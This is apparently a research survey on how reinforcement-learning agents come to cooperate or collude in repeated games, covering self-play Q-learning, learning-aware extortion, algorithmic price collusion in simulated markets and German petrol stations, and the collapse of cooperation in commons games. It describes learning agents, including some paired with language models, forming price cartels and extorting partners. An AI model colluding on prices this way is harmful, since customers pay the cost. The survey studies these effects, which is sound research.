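In self-play, both players use the same Q-table, so neither has to start cooperating alone, which is the main obstacle to cooperation. When $Q(DD,D)$, the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection, drops below $Q(DD,C)$, both players try cooperating in the same round and each earns 3.6. With separate tables, one agent would usually switch before the other and earn 1.8, which can lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call the self-play assumption the major limitation of their analysis.

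*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied agents with separate tables and the same one-round memory. They used a close relative of Q-learning that averages over the agent's possible next actions instead of assuming the best one. At most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points led to Pavlov when averaged equations removed the sampling noise, but the share rose above 80 per cent when agents learned from real, noisy experience.

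The switch to cooperation took about a million steps when the agents updated after every round and about 100,000 when they learned from large batches. In the batch runs, the shares of pairs playing always defect and grim trigger first grew and then shrank, so many pairs must have held one of these policies for a while before leaving it. The published curves show shares of 1,000 runs, so they would rise gradually even if each pair switched abruptly.

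Pavlov is stable only if the agents are patient enough, and the formula of Barfuss and Meylahn shows that agents must be more patient if they explore more. In one of their games, the discount factor has to exceed 0.5 when exploration is negligible, 0.6 when agents choose at random 10 per cent of the time, and 0.93 at 30 per cent.

Bertrand and colleagues extend their theorem to small amounts of exploration, with a weaker guarantee. With high probability, the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift, and under lose-shift they cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, each 2,000 steps long, low exploration and small learning rates made cooperation most likely. When the players took the lower-rated action 20 per cent of the time, no run reached cooperation.

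Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the table on random play to get suitable starting values. In the example, their formulas put every estimate for defecting at 7.25 and every estimate for cooperating at 7.05 after such training. This breaks the condition that $Q(DD,C)$ be below 6.5. The update rule still leads to Pavlov within ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But if the players begin by defecting and every estimate for cooperating starts near zero, they never cooperate unless they explore.

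A designer can't set these values directly in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small network by deep Q-learning, in which a network replaces the table, first against a random opponent and then against itself while exploration fell from 50 to 1 per cent. The network still observed only the last round. In five runs, it went from always defect to Pavlov, but by a different path. It began to cooperate after CD, when its partner had just exploited it, then after DD and then after CC. It went back to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000 of 10,000, which completed the change to Pavlov.

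The experiment therefore supports the tabular proof's end point more than its mechanism, because the proof has no stage in which the agents cooperate after CD. Exploration also fell while the agents learned, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The settings list a decay of exploration over 600 steps. If those are training iterations, exploration was already low when the last change came. Bertrand and colleagues don't measure how long each change took.

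### Cooperation by way of extortion

Agents can also reach cooperation by influencing how their partners learn, which requires neither a shared table nor optimistic starting values.

Unlike an ordinary independent learner, a learning-aware agent accounts for how its own actions will change what its partner learns. LOLA, an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by calculating how the partner's next learning steps would respond to a change in the agent's own policy. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it wasn't clear why. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traced the cooperation to extortion.

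Extortion here means a strategy that rewards the partner for cooperating but keeps most of the gain. In the game that Meulemans and colleagues used, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Consider an agent that cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
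| CC | 0.8 |
| CD | 0.3 |
| DC | 0.5 |
| DD | 0 |

Against the extorting agent, a partner that always defects ends up with nothing, while one that always cooperates averages 0.43 a round. The extorting agent then averages 1.29, exactly three times as much as its partner and more than it would get from mutual cooperation. An ordinary learner therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

If two agents with this extortion strategy meet, they soon both defect and earn nothing. Each could earn more by cooperating more, since the other's strategy rewards cooperation. In the simulations of Meulemans and colleagues, this mutual pressure moved the agents from extortion to cooperation.

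Mixed groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents reached cooperation even from permanent defection, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without ordinary learners, the agents had no way to learn that their behaviour could change a partner's. LOLA gets the same mixture by modelling its partner as an ordinary learner that starts from the partner's current policy. When LOLA predicted many learning steps ahead, the modelled learner drifted too far from the real partner, and both agents kept trying to extort each other.

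The resulting agents cooperate only with some partners. When Meulemans and colleagues trained neural networks this way, the networks cooperated with each other and extorted ordinary learners. They had to infer which kind of partner they faced from the partner's moves.

### Varied partners instead of special learners

Learning-aware training requires the designer to build in assumptions about how partners learn, or to separate fast learners from slow ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without doing either. Their agents were recurrent neural networks that took the whole history of the current game as input. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating on the opening move and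 after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Games lasted 100 rounds, and no agent was given its opponent's identity. They ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

The fixed partners varied so much that no single strategy did well against all of them. The networks had to learn to identify a partner from its moves and adapt during the game. This adaptation, called in-context learning, doesn't change the network's parameters. An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted in the same way as an ordinary learner, but much faster.

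Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies and confirmed that it adapted to new partners within a game. They then froze it and trained a fresh agent against it, which learned extortion. With a standard method called advantage actor–critic, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 a round, more than each agent earns from mutual cooperation. With their own method, predictive policy improvement, it earned about 0.9, still more than its partner. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

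Two variations on the full experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the partners with fixed strategies, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt. In the other, they kept the same mix of partners but told each agent at the start either its partner's exact fixed strategy or that its partner was another learner. The second result is stronger evidence for the mechanism because the only change was that agents no longer had to infer anything about their partners from the moves.

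Cooperation doesn't always last. Pairs of extorting agents trained with actor–critic learning moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The game also has a known last round, which in theory undermines cooperation, but they argue that networks this small behave over 100 rounds much as they would in an endless game.

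The learning curves suggest that the change to cooperation was spread over a good part of training, unlike the one-round switches in the shared table. Predictive policy improvement ran for 30 phases, with 20,000 new games in each. At phase 8, the agents were partway through the change. They tried to extort each other early in a game, then cooperated more later in the same game.

The method also tends to make change gradual. In each phase, it trains a network to predict how games unfold, uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the agent's choices slightly towards actions that did well in the simulations. An estimated advantage of ten points raises an action's odds by only about 10 per cent. The next phase trains a new network from scratch on all the games so far.

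These curves are averages over ten seeds, so they could hide faster changes in individual runs. At least for predictive policy improvement, they also don't follow the parameters of one continuously trained network. The evidence supports a change of strategy caused by the mixture of partners, but not a phase transition, meaning a sudden change during training.

### Differences between learners

A mixture of learning speeds can have a similar effect in a large population. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other and adjusted their strategies to raise their own payoffs. Each strategy consisted of reciprocity, the chance that an agent cooperated after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance that it cooperated after its partner defected.

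The population ended in permanent defection when all agents learned at the same rate, but near generous tit-for-tat when their rates varied around the same average. This strategy almost always returns cooperation, and here it forgave about half of all defections. In both cases, the population first lost nearly all its forgiveness. At that point, more agents were already defecting unconditionally in the population with varied rates, but some of its slow learners still had high reciprocity, which was enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the others.

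Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by swapping the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The population that began with varied rates still reached cooperation after they gave all its agents the same low rate, and the one that began with equal rates still ended in defection after they varied its agents' rates. Each population's outcome was therefore largely settled by the time of the swap, when cooperation still looked lost and average forgiveness would not have distinguished the two populations.

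This study also compares groups of different sizes, which most studies that claim a phase transition do not. As the benefit of cooperation and the variety of learning rates changed, groups of 10 agents gave mixed results, whereas groups of 1,000 showed a sharp boundary between defection and cooperation. This is evidence that the change in where training ends up becomes sharper as groups grow, although three group sizes are too few to show what happens in the limit. Cooperation developed slowly. It took until step 5,800 for all agents to reach the highest level of reciprocity, and forgiveness kept adjusting long after that.

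Random noise in the updates could replace varied learning rates in the large population, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting. This is consistent with the results of Barfuss and Meylahn, whose pairs used a different learning rule and could learn Pavlov. Wolfe and Plotkin's model excludes Pavlov because its strategies respond only to the partner's last move, while Pavlov also depends on the agent's own last move.

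### Partners and cartels

Bertrand and colleagues describe this switch as both cooperation and collusion. They note that reinforcement learning researchers usually want agents to escape mutual defection, while economists worry about the switch because the agents may be competing sellers. Researchers have studied this case in pricing experiments and with language models.

The learning process is the same whether agents are cooperating on a shared task or colluding. If "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting, the worked example shows two sellers forming a cartel. They compete for 17 rounds, alternate between high and low prices for 12, and then keep prices high. Collusion in the strict sense also requires a punishment for undercutting, which Pavlov provides. The switch raises each seller's reward from 2 to 3.6, just as it would for two partners sharing a task,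 and the table leaves out the customers' losses.

Measures that make self-interested learners more likely to switch to cooperation may also make them more likely to collude. Weis and colleagues present training with varied partners as a scalable path to cooperative agents, and Barfuss and Meylahn note that their findings are relevant both to designing cooperative algorithms and to regulating collusion. A developer who sees joint rewards jump during training therefore has to check who else the agents' actions affect before deciding whether to keep the new checkpoint.

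## Does price collusion appear suddenly?

Economists study the switch to collusion by letting pricing algorithms compete in simulated markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built a market for two Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), and many later studies have reused it.

### The pricing game

In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same moment. Their products are similar but not identical, so a seller that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers, though not all. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Calvano and colleagues measure how far profits have moved from the first towards the second:

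$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ is the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

Each seller remembers both prices from the previous period. Its table has 225 rows, one for every pair of prices, with 15 estimates in each. The sellers can't communicate. They start by choosing prices at random and explore less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

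The average index ended between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning rate and how fast exploration fell. In the main example, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

### Learned punishment

High prices alone don't prove collusion in the strict sense, because the sellers may have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran a forced-deviation test. They held both learned strategies fixed, made one seller cut its price for a single period, and watched what happened.

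The other seller cut its price too, and the two then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, however large the original cut. On average, the price war cost the seller that started it 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

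The sellers also priced almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. Sellers without memory, which can't react to a price cut, ended with prices only slightly above the competitive level. So did sellers that gave little weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, their index was 0.16, and the spacing of the 15 prices could account for about 0.12 of that. As the discount factor decreased from 0.85, the average index fell smoothly, without the abrupt boundary that a phase transition in this control parameter would produce.

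Learned punishment can also make competition unstable. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) analysed actor–critic learners that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. They can learn the competitive outcome if they react only to the last price, but with certain richer information about the past, they never settle there. In one simulation, learners that started close to the competitive outcome moved away from it and ended near a collusive one, with no change of settings. Possnig's theory concerns where learning ends and doesn't give the speed of this shift.

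### How prices rise during training

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market learn slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average to converge. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, although a firm could do much of the training in simulation, where it takes seconds.

Profits begin to rise much earlier. The average index is fairly high from the start, but only because random prices are above the competitive price on average. Calvano and colleagues correct for this by comparing the sellers with hypothetical sellers that charge the competitive price whenever they aren't exploring. A modest gain over this benchmark appears early and grows gradually.

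This curve has no visible jump, but it averages 1,000 sessions, so it could hide jumps in individual sessions. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. In others, they settled on two different prices or kept cycling through prices.

Exploration also hides sudden changes in the sellers' preferences. Under the schedule in the main example, a seller still chooses at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. Even if a seller comes to prefer a new price in a single period, the change therefore shows up only gradually in profits.

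### High prices without threats

Single runs are easier to follow in a simpler model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learners without memory, which can't punish each other. They found that these learners can still keep prices high through "spontaneous coupling", in which the two learners' estimates become linked because both learn from the same sequence of moves.

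One of their examples has two sellers that can each charge 2 or 0.5. Production costs nothing, all customers go to the cheaper seller, and equal prices split the market. With demand equal to 3 minus the lower price, a seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Charge 0.5** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The low price always earns more, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that neither seller takes account of the future, and that each moves its estimate for the price it has just charged a tenth of the way towards the profit it earned. Seller A has recently explored the low price a few times while B's price was high, and now rates the low price slightly above the high one. Without further exploration, the next rounds go as follows, with estimates shown at the start of each round:

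| Round | A's estimate for 2 | A's estimate for 0.5 | B's estimate for 2 | B's estimate for 0.5 | Prices charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.000 | 0.950 | A low, B high |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.043 | 0.900 | 0.950 | Both low |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 0.900 | 0.918 | Both low |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.888 | Both high |

In round 1, B earns nothing and its estimate for the high price drops, so it switches to the low price as well. Both sellers then earn 0.625, which lowers their estimates for the low price. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither seller is charging it. By round 4 both rate the high price above the low one again, so they return to it together and earn 1 each.

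A has learned that undercutting doesn't last, but not that it earns nothing when it is the only seller charging the high price. New exploratory price cuts can start the cycle again, because a cut raises the estimate for the low price held by the seller that tries it and lowers its rival's estimate for the high price.

These starting values make both sellers return to the high price in the same round. With other values, one seller may return first, earn nothing and go back to the low price, so the low-price phase can last longer or become permanent. Banchio and Mantegazza's proofs for this kind of learner assume that both start with identical estimates, which avoids this problem. In their simulations without that assumption, the learners behave chaotically but cooperate for a similar share of the time.

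In one of those simulations, two learners play the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3.6, 1.8, 3.8 and 2. They mostly cooperate, but occasionally they switch to defection and soon switch back. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, also found alternating phases of cooperation and defection, separated by phases in which one learner cooperates more than the other. The changes in a single run are abrupt, but they recur in both directions and so don't mark a lasting move from competition to collusion.

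### What removes the coupling

Coupling depends on stale estimates. Suppose the sellers use synchronous updating, in which each seller also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge after every round, using the profit that price would have earned. In rounds 2 and 3 of the example, the high price would have earned nothing, so A's estimate for it falls to 0.81, below its estimate of 0.964 for the low price. The estimate for the high price then keeps falling towards zero while the estimate for the low price approaches 0.625, and the sellers never return to the high price.

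Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this. If one action is always best, a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate learns to take that action. The result explains simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which sellers priced competitively with synchronous updating and charged more without it.

Frequent exploration works in a similar way, because a seller that often tries the high price during a cheap phase finds out that it earns nothing. Banchio and Mantegazza calculated how much exploration this takes in the family of prisoner's dilemmas that Bertrand and colleagues also used, where mutual cooperation pays $2g$. In their averaged equations, learners with identical starting estimates can stay coupled only if the exploration rate is below

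$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

The threshold is 18 per cent for $g = 1.2$. For $g = 1.8$, which gives the payoffs above, it is 67 per cent, far more than the usual 10 per cent or less in such studies. Below the threshold, the learners either become coupled or settle on defection, depending on their starting estimates, while above it they always settle on defection.

The share of time that coupled learners prefer cooperation drops abruptly at the threshold. For $g = 1.8$, the paper's formula implies that this share is 99 per cent at an exploration rate of 10 per cent, about 90 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent, and 50 per cent just below the threshold. Just above the threshold, it is zero. The outcome of training therefore changes suddenly as the exploration rate varies, but the jump is exact only in the averaged equations.

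In real training, sampling noise might eventually break the coupling. Conjeaud cites proofs that, as exploration approaches zero, defection is the only long-run outcome for learners of this kind. High prices from coupling may therefore be metastable, lasting a long time but eventually ending.

### An experiment with persistent partners

Coupling needs learners that keep meeting each other. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether repeatedly meeting the same rival raises prices. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in September 2026, before the first main run. Registering these in advance prevents researchers from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results.

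Each run had four agents in 16 two-seller markets. A Q-table set the prices, and the small language model attached to it had almost no influence on them. Agents kept the same partner throughout in half the runs and changed partners at random about every 50 rounds in the rest. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rivals' prices and whether they could send messages. This gave eight conditions with five runs each, for a total of 40. Each run lasted 8,000 rounds, with a checkpoint every 1,000.

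The table shows how much difference it made to keep the same partner, with 95 per cent intervals where the paper gives them:

| Outcome | Effect of keeping the same partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Profit index, averaged over training | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | Registered, main test |
| Learned punishment | Inconclusive | Registered |
| Profit index at the end, rival's price hidden | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | Post hoc |
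| Profit index at the end, rival's price visible | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | Post hoc |
| Profit index after a million rounds, hidden | +0.59 | Exploratory |
| Profit index after a million rounds, visible | +0.08 | Exploratory |

The main result is strong because all 20 pairs of runs showed an effect in the same direction. The split between hidden and visible prices is less secure because Arslan and colleagues made it after the fact. It suggests that sellers who can see each other's prices eventually reach high prices even if they keep changing partners, so a permanent partner mostly speeds them up. When prices are hidden, a permanent partner appears to have a lasting effect.

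Agents that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so high prices in runs with hidden prices must have another cause. A test for punishment alone would miss these cases, but a check for profitable price cuts would catch most of them. When prices were hidden and partners stayed together, a price cut would have been immediately profitable and drawn no response in 80 per cent of the tests (also a post hoc finding).

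Arslan and colleagues also point out a flaw in the usual forced-deviation test. A seller that maximises only its current profit will often lower its price when its rival does, even if it isn't punishing the rival. Where the rival could see the cut, this ordinary response accounted for a third to a half of what the test would otherwise have counted as punishment. This objection is weaker for Calvano and colleagues' results, because an ordinary response should grow with the size of the cut, and their sellers' response hardly grew.

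After seeing four of the five sets of runs, Arslan and colleagues chose spontaneous coupling as a possible explanation and tested it on plain Q-learners. In 25 new sets of runs, keeping the same partner raised the index by 0.31. The effect vanished with only two agents, because changing partners then meant meeting the same one again. With synchronous updating, the effect was very slightly negative. Coupling predicts both changes, but it also predicts near-competitive prices under synchronous updating, which didn't appear.

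Another possible explanation is that an agent with several partners responds to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. Arslan and colleagues conclude that their evidence is consistent with coupling but doesn't establish it.

### Are the high prices only a failure to explore?

Some economists doubt that pricing algorithms learn to collude. Abada and Lambin, for example, attribute the apparent collusion of independent Q-learners to imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model in which firms explore for a limited time and then always charge the price they rate highest. With some probability, they lock in a high price because they never learned that undercutting it is more profitable. The argument doesn't depend on the price being high, so firms can lock in the competitive price in the same way.

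Chica and colleagues give a lower bound for this probability that counts only one path, on which every firm charges the same price throughout exploration. The bound proves that lock-in can happen, but not that it is common. They also describe tables of estimates that do lead firms to punish price cuts, so one explanation can be right in some runs and the other in others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, that sellers that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their original experiment supports this. In the main example, about half the sessions ended with each seller playing a best response to the other, and on average sellers lost only 0.2 per cent by not playing a best response. More exploration would therefore have gained them little, at least against the rival each had trained with.

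Competing firms might also not choose settings that lead to collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, and simulated all million combinations. When each designer chose the best settings in response to the other's, the final prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required the designers to choose their settings jointly, which Carissimo and colleagues regard as explicit collusion.

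Conjeaud let firms choose only their exploration rates and reached a milder conclusion. A firm gains by exploring more than its rival, because its algorithm then discovers sooner that defection pays. Both firms therefore explore more than would be best for them jointly, which weakens collusion but never removes it. The two studies differ partly because Carissimo and colleagues count the profits that firms lose while learning, whereas Conjeaud counts only the long-run average. Both imply that the high index in the original experiment depends on settings that the researchers chose for both sellers. (Collusion can also fail when a trained seller meets a new rival.)

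### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared the margins of stations that adopted the software with those of stations that didn't. No record showed which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a station's pricing pattern. They found that most breaks came at about the time the software spread.

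A station might adopt software because its margins are already changing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Harrington (2024) quotes the study as finding that, in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. Possnig cites a figure of 28 per cent from a 2020 version of the study.

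This pattern is what one would expect if the software weakens competition. If it only helped each station set better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too.

The study by Assad and colleagues doesn't show what any algorithm learned. Its data are public records of prices, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in their summary of the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They contain no checkpoints, learning rules or forced deviations. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, but it may also have followed fixed rules that respond quickly to rivals. Harrington notes that many stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so a shared design is another possibility. Assad and colleagues use abrupt structural breaks to date the arrival of the software, but these breaks don't show whether what it had learned changed suddenly.

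### How sudden is the change?

The checkpoints from Arslan and colleagues are the best available evidence of when collusion appears among learning sellers. Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by only 0.002 at round 1,000. The difference reached 0.29 by round 2,000 and stayed at about 0.33 from round 5,000. Most of the effect therefore appeared within one eighth of the run.

That is fast, but the figures average 16 pairs of runs, and nobody took measurements between the two checkpoints. Exploration also fell from about 16 to 9 per cent in that interval. The index at each checkpoint is based on the prices the sellers rate highest, which can jump when two nearly equal estimates cross. The results would fit a steady change over several hundred rounds as well as they fit a jump in each run.

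Arslan and colleagues also varied how often agents changed partners. With prices visible, the average index of plain Q-learners was 0.68 if partners never changed and 0.40 if they changed with a probability of one quarter at each opportunity. More frequent changes made little further difference. A run contains about 160 such opportunities, so even a probability of one quarter, the lowest tested above zero, means about 40 changes of partner. The apparent threshold could therefore be a gradual drop at lower rates.

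Coupled learners can change prices suddenly, within a few rounds, and in the averaged equations coupling suddenly becomes impossible once exploration passes a certain level. For collusion upheld by punishment, the evidence so far is an average that changes gradually. Punishment may also develop later than high prices. Arslan and colleagues could not establish it after 8,000 rounds, but after a million rounds nine of ten runs with visible prices showed a full pattern of price cut and recovery. To find out whether punishment appears suddenly, researchers would have to hold exploration constant and repeat the forced-deviation test at closely spaced checkpoints of single runs.

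## When does learned cooperation collapse?

Cooperation among learning agents can end when the agents acquire a skill that makes harmless behaviour harmful, face different partners, or drift away from a pattern that was never stable. A less obvious cause, seen in recent experiments, is the learning algorithm itself, which can erase cooperation even when the agents' incentives stay the same.

### The commons game

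The harvesting experiment that Perolat and colleagues published in 2017 is the classic case of a new skill doing the damage. Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples. Whether a missing apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it:

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

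If the agents pick every apple in a patch, it stays empty until the map resets at the end of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. An agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple it picks, but all twelve agents share the loss of future growth.

Agents can also fire a time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but firing it takes a little harvesting time, and the agent it hits can't collect apples until it returns.

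Each agent learned separately by deep Q-learning, with its own small network and a partial view of the map. Perolat and colleagues also trained one agent alone on a smaller map. Its harvest improved steadily, and it learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. An agent can therefore learn restraint by this method when it alone bears the losses from overharvesting.

### Four measures of a group

One agent's reward is a poor guide to the state of a group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. Let $r_t^i$ be the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $R^i$ its total over an episode of $T$ steps with $N$ agents. Efficiency $U$ and equality $E$ are

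$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same, and with twelve agents it falls to 1/12 if one agent takes everything. Sustainability $S$ and peace $P$ are

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT-\sum_i\sum_t I(o_t^i)\right]}{T}$$

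Here $t^i$ is the average time at which agent $i$ collects its rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, $S$ is about 500 if the harvest is steady and much lower if the apples run out early. $I(o_t^i)$ is 1 when agent $i$ is in time-out and 0 otherwise, so $P$ is the average number of agents in play. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides peace by the number of agents, so it becomes a share between 0 and 1.

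### From clumsy to destructive harvesting

At the start of training, the agents wander at random and pick any apples they come across. They harvest too clumsily to deplete the stock, and efficiency is already close to its peak. Over the next several hundred episodes, they learn to head for dense patches and to stop firing the beam, which gains them nothing, so peace rises. The agents were leaving apples only because they lacked the skill to take them, although plentiful apples and little conflict could be mistaken for cooperation.

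By about episode 900, the agents harvest apples faster than the apples regrow. Sustainability, which has been falling slowly, suddenly drops. At the worst point, the agents strip the map by about step 500 of each episode and collect fewer than half as many apples as they did when they acted at random. An agent that held back alone would not save the apples, because the others would take what it left.

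The decline took about 600 episodes, from about episode 900 to about episode 1,500, in a run of at least 3,900. The regrowth rule probably made it steeper, because harvesting slightly faster can remove the last apple from a patch, after which no more grow there. Exploration also fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training, which may have contributed by making the harvesting less random.

Efficiency and sustainability begin to recover at about episode 1,500 because of conflict between agents. The agents first learn to put rivals in time-out when apples are scarce, which leaves more for themselves, and then learn to do it when apples are more plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the stock lasts for the whole episode. Efficiency and sustainability end slightly above their original levels, while peace keeps falling. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the time-out beam,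 the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

Later papers disagree about this recovery. Caftory and colleagues write that the agents adopt harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward against preservation. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of rivals, not to voluntary restraint. The fall in peace and the run without the beam favour the second account, as does an experiment in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent guarded a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map.

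The agents' incentives also changed as they learned, although the rules stayed fixed. Perolat and colleagues compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group did best when seven agents didn't use it. A developer who tracked only efficiency would have seen the group recover from a crisis but missed the conflict that produced the recovery.

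### Later versions of the harvest

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) found a similar rise and fall with just two agents and a different learning method, actor–critic. The pair's total reward climbed quickly to a peak, then dropped and settled well below it. By the end of an episode, hardly any apples were left.

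Wei and colleagues report the same pattern for agents that each received the average of both agents' rewards. These agents had no private interest in overharvesting, so selfishness may not be the whole explanation. The agents may have learned the immediate value of an apple much sooner than the delayed harm of picking it. The drop disappeared when they gave enough weight to each other's future rewards. But each method ran with only one random seed in this game, so the comparison is weak evidence.

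Conflict doesn't always help the harvest recover. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) extended training in a version of the game from 7 million to 14 million frames. Most of the learners with the paper's own reward designs barely changed in the second half, but one, with a setting that encouraged less random behaviour, collapsed into beam fights. The published curves average eight seeds, so they don't show how quickly any single run collapsed.

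Agents can also learn to leave the work to others. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), language models played a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The agents cleaned actively at first, but they did less over successive trials, and fewer and fewer of them took part. Their notes show that some decided, after a successful trial, to rely on others. The decline was gradual, and the paper doesn't describe it as a sudden collapse.

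### Cooperation that was never stable

Goll and colleagues' two Q-learners cooperated for about two million steps, then stopped without needing any new skill. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The agents remember nothing about earlier rounds, so they can't punish defection. Cooperation lasts because they rarely find out what defection would earn, even though mutual cooperation is not a fixed point of the learning process and has no basin of attraction.

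In the paper, the discount factor is 0.8, so once both agents cooperate in almost every round, each agent's estimate for cooperating approaches $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. A single defection would be worth $5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 17$, so an agent with accurate estimates would prefer to defect. But a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken.

Suppose that the estimate for defecting is still 0 at this point. With Boltzmann exploration at a level of 1, the chance of defecting is $1/(1+e^{15})$, or about one round in 3.3 million. With a learning rate of 0.01, one defection raises the estimate by a hundredth of the shortfall, or 0.17. That small rise makes the next defection about 19 per cent more likely, so the process speeds itself up:

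| Estimate for defecting | Average wait for the next defection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 million rounds |
| 5 | 22,000 rounds |
| 10 | 149 rounds |
| 14 | 4 rounds |

On average, the estimate for defecting takes about 20 million rounds to rise from 0 to 5, and then only about 200,000 more to reach the estimate for cooperating. At 5, about 99 per cent of the rounds before the two estimates meet have passed, but the agent still defects only once in 22,000 rounds, so an observer watching its moves would see almost no sign that cooperation is about to end.

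The length of the plateau depends strongly on the starting estimate. If the estimate for defecting starts at 2 instead of 0, the plateau is less than a sixth as long. The run that lasted two million steps began with one agent cooperating 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. In the averaged model of Goll and colleagues, two agents that both begin at 90 per cent cooperate for longer. The paper gives this duration as four billion steps in the text but 40 million in a figure caption, and the model's equations support the caption.

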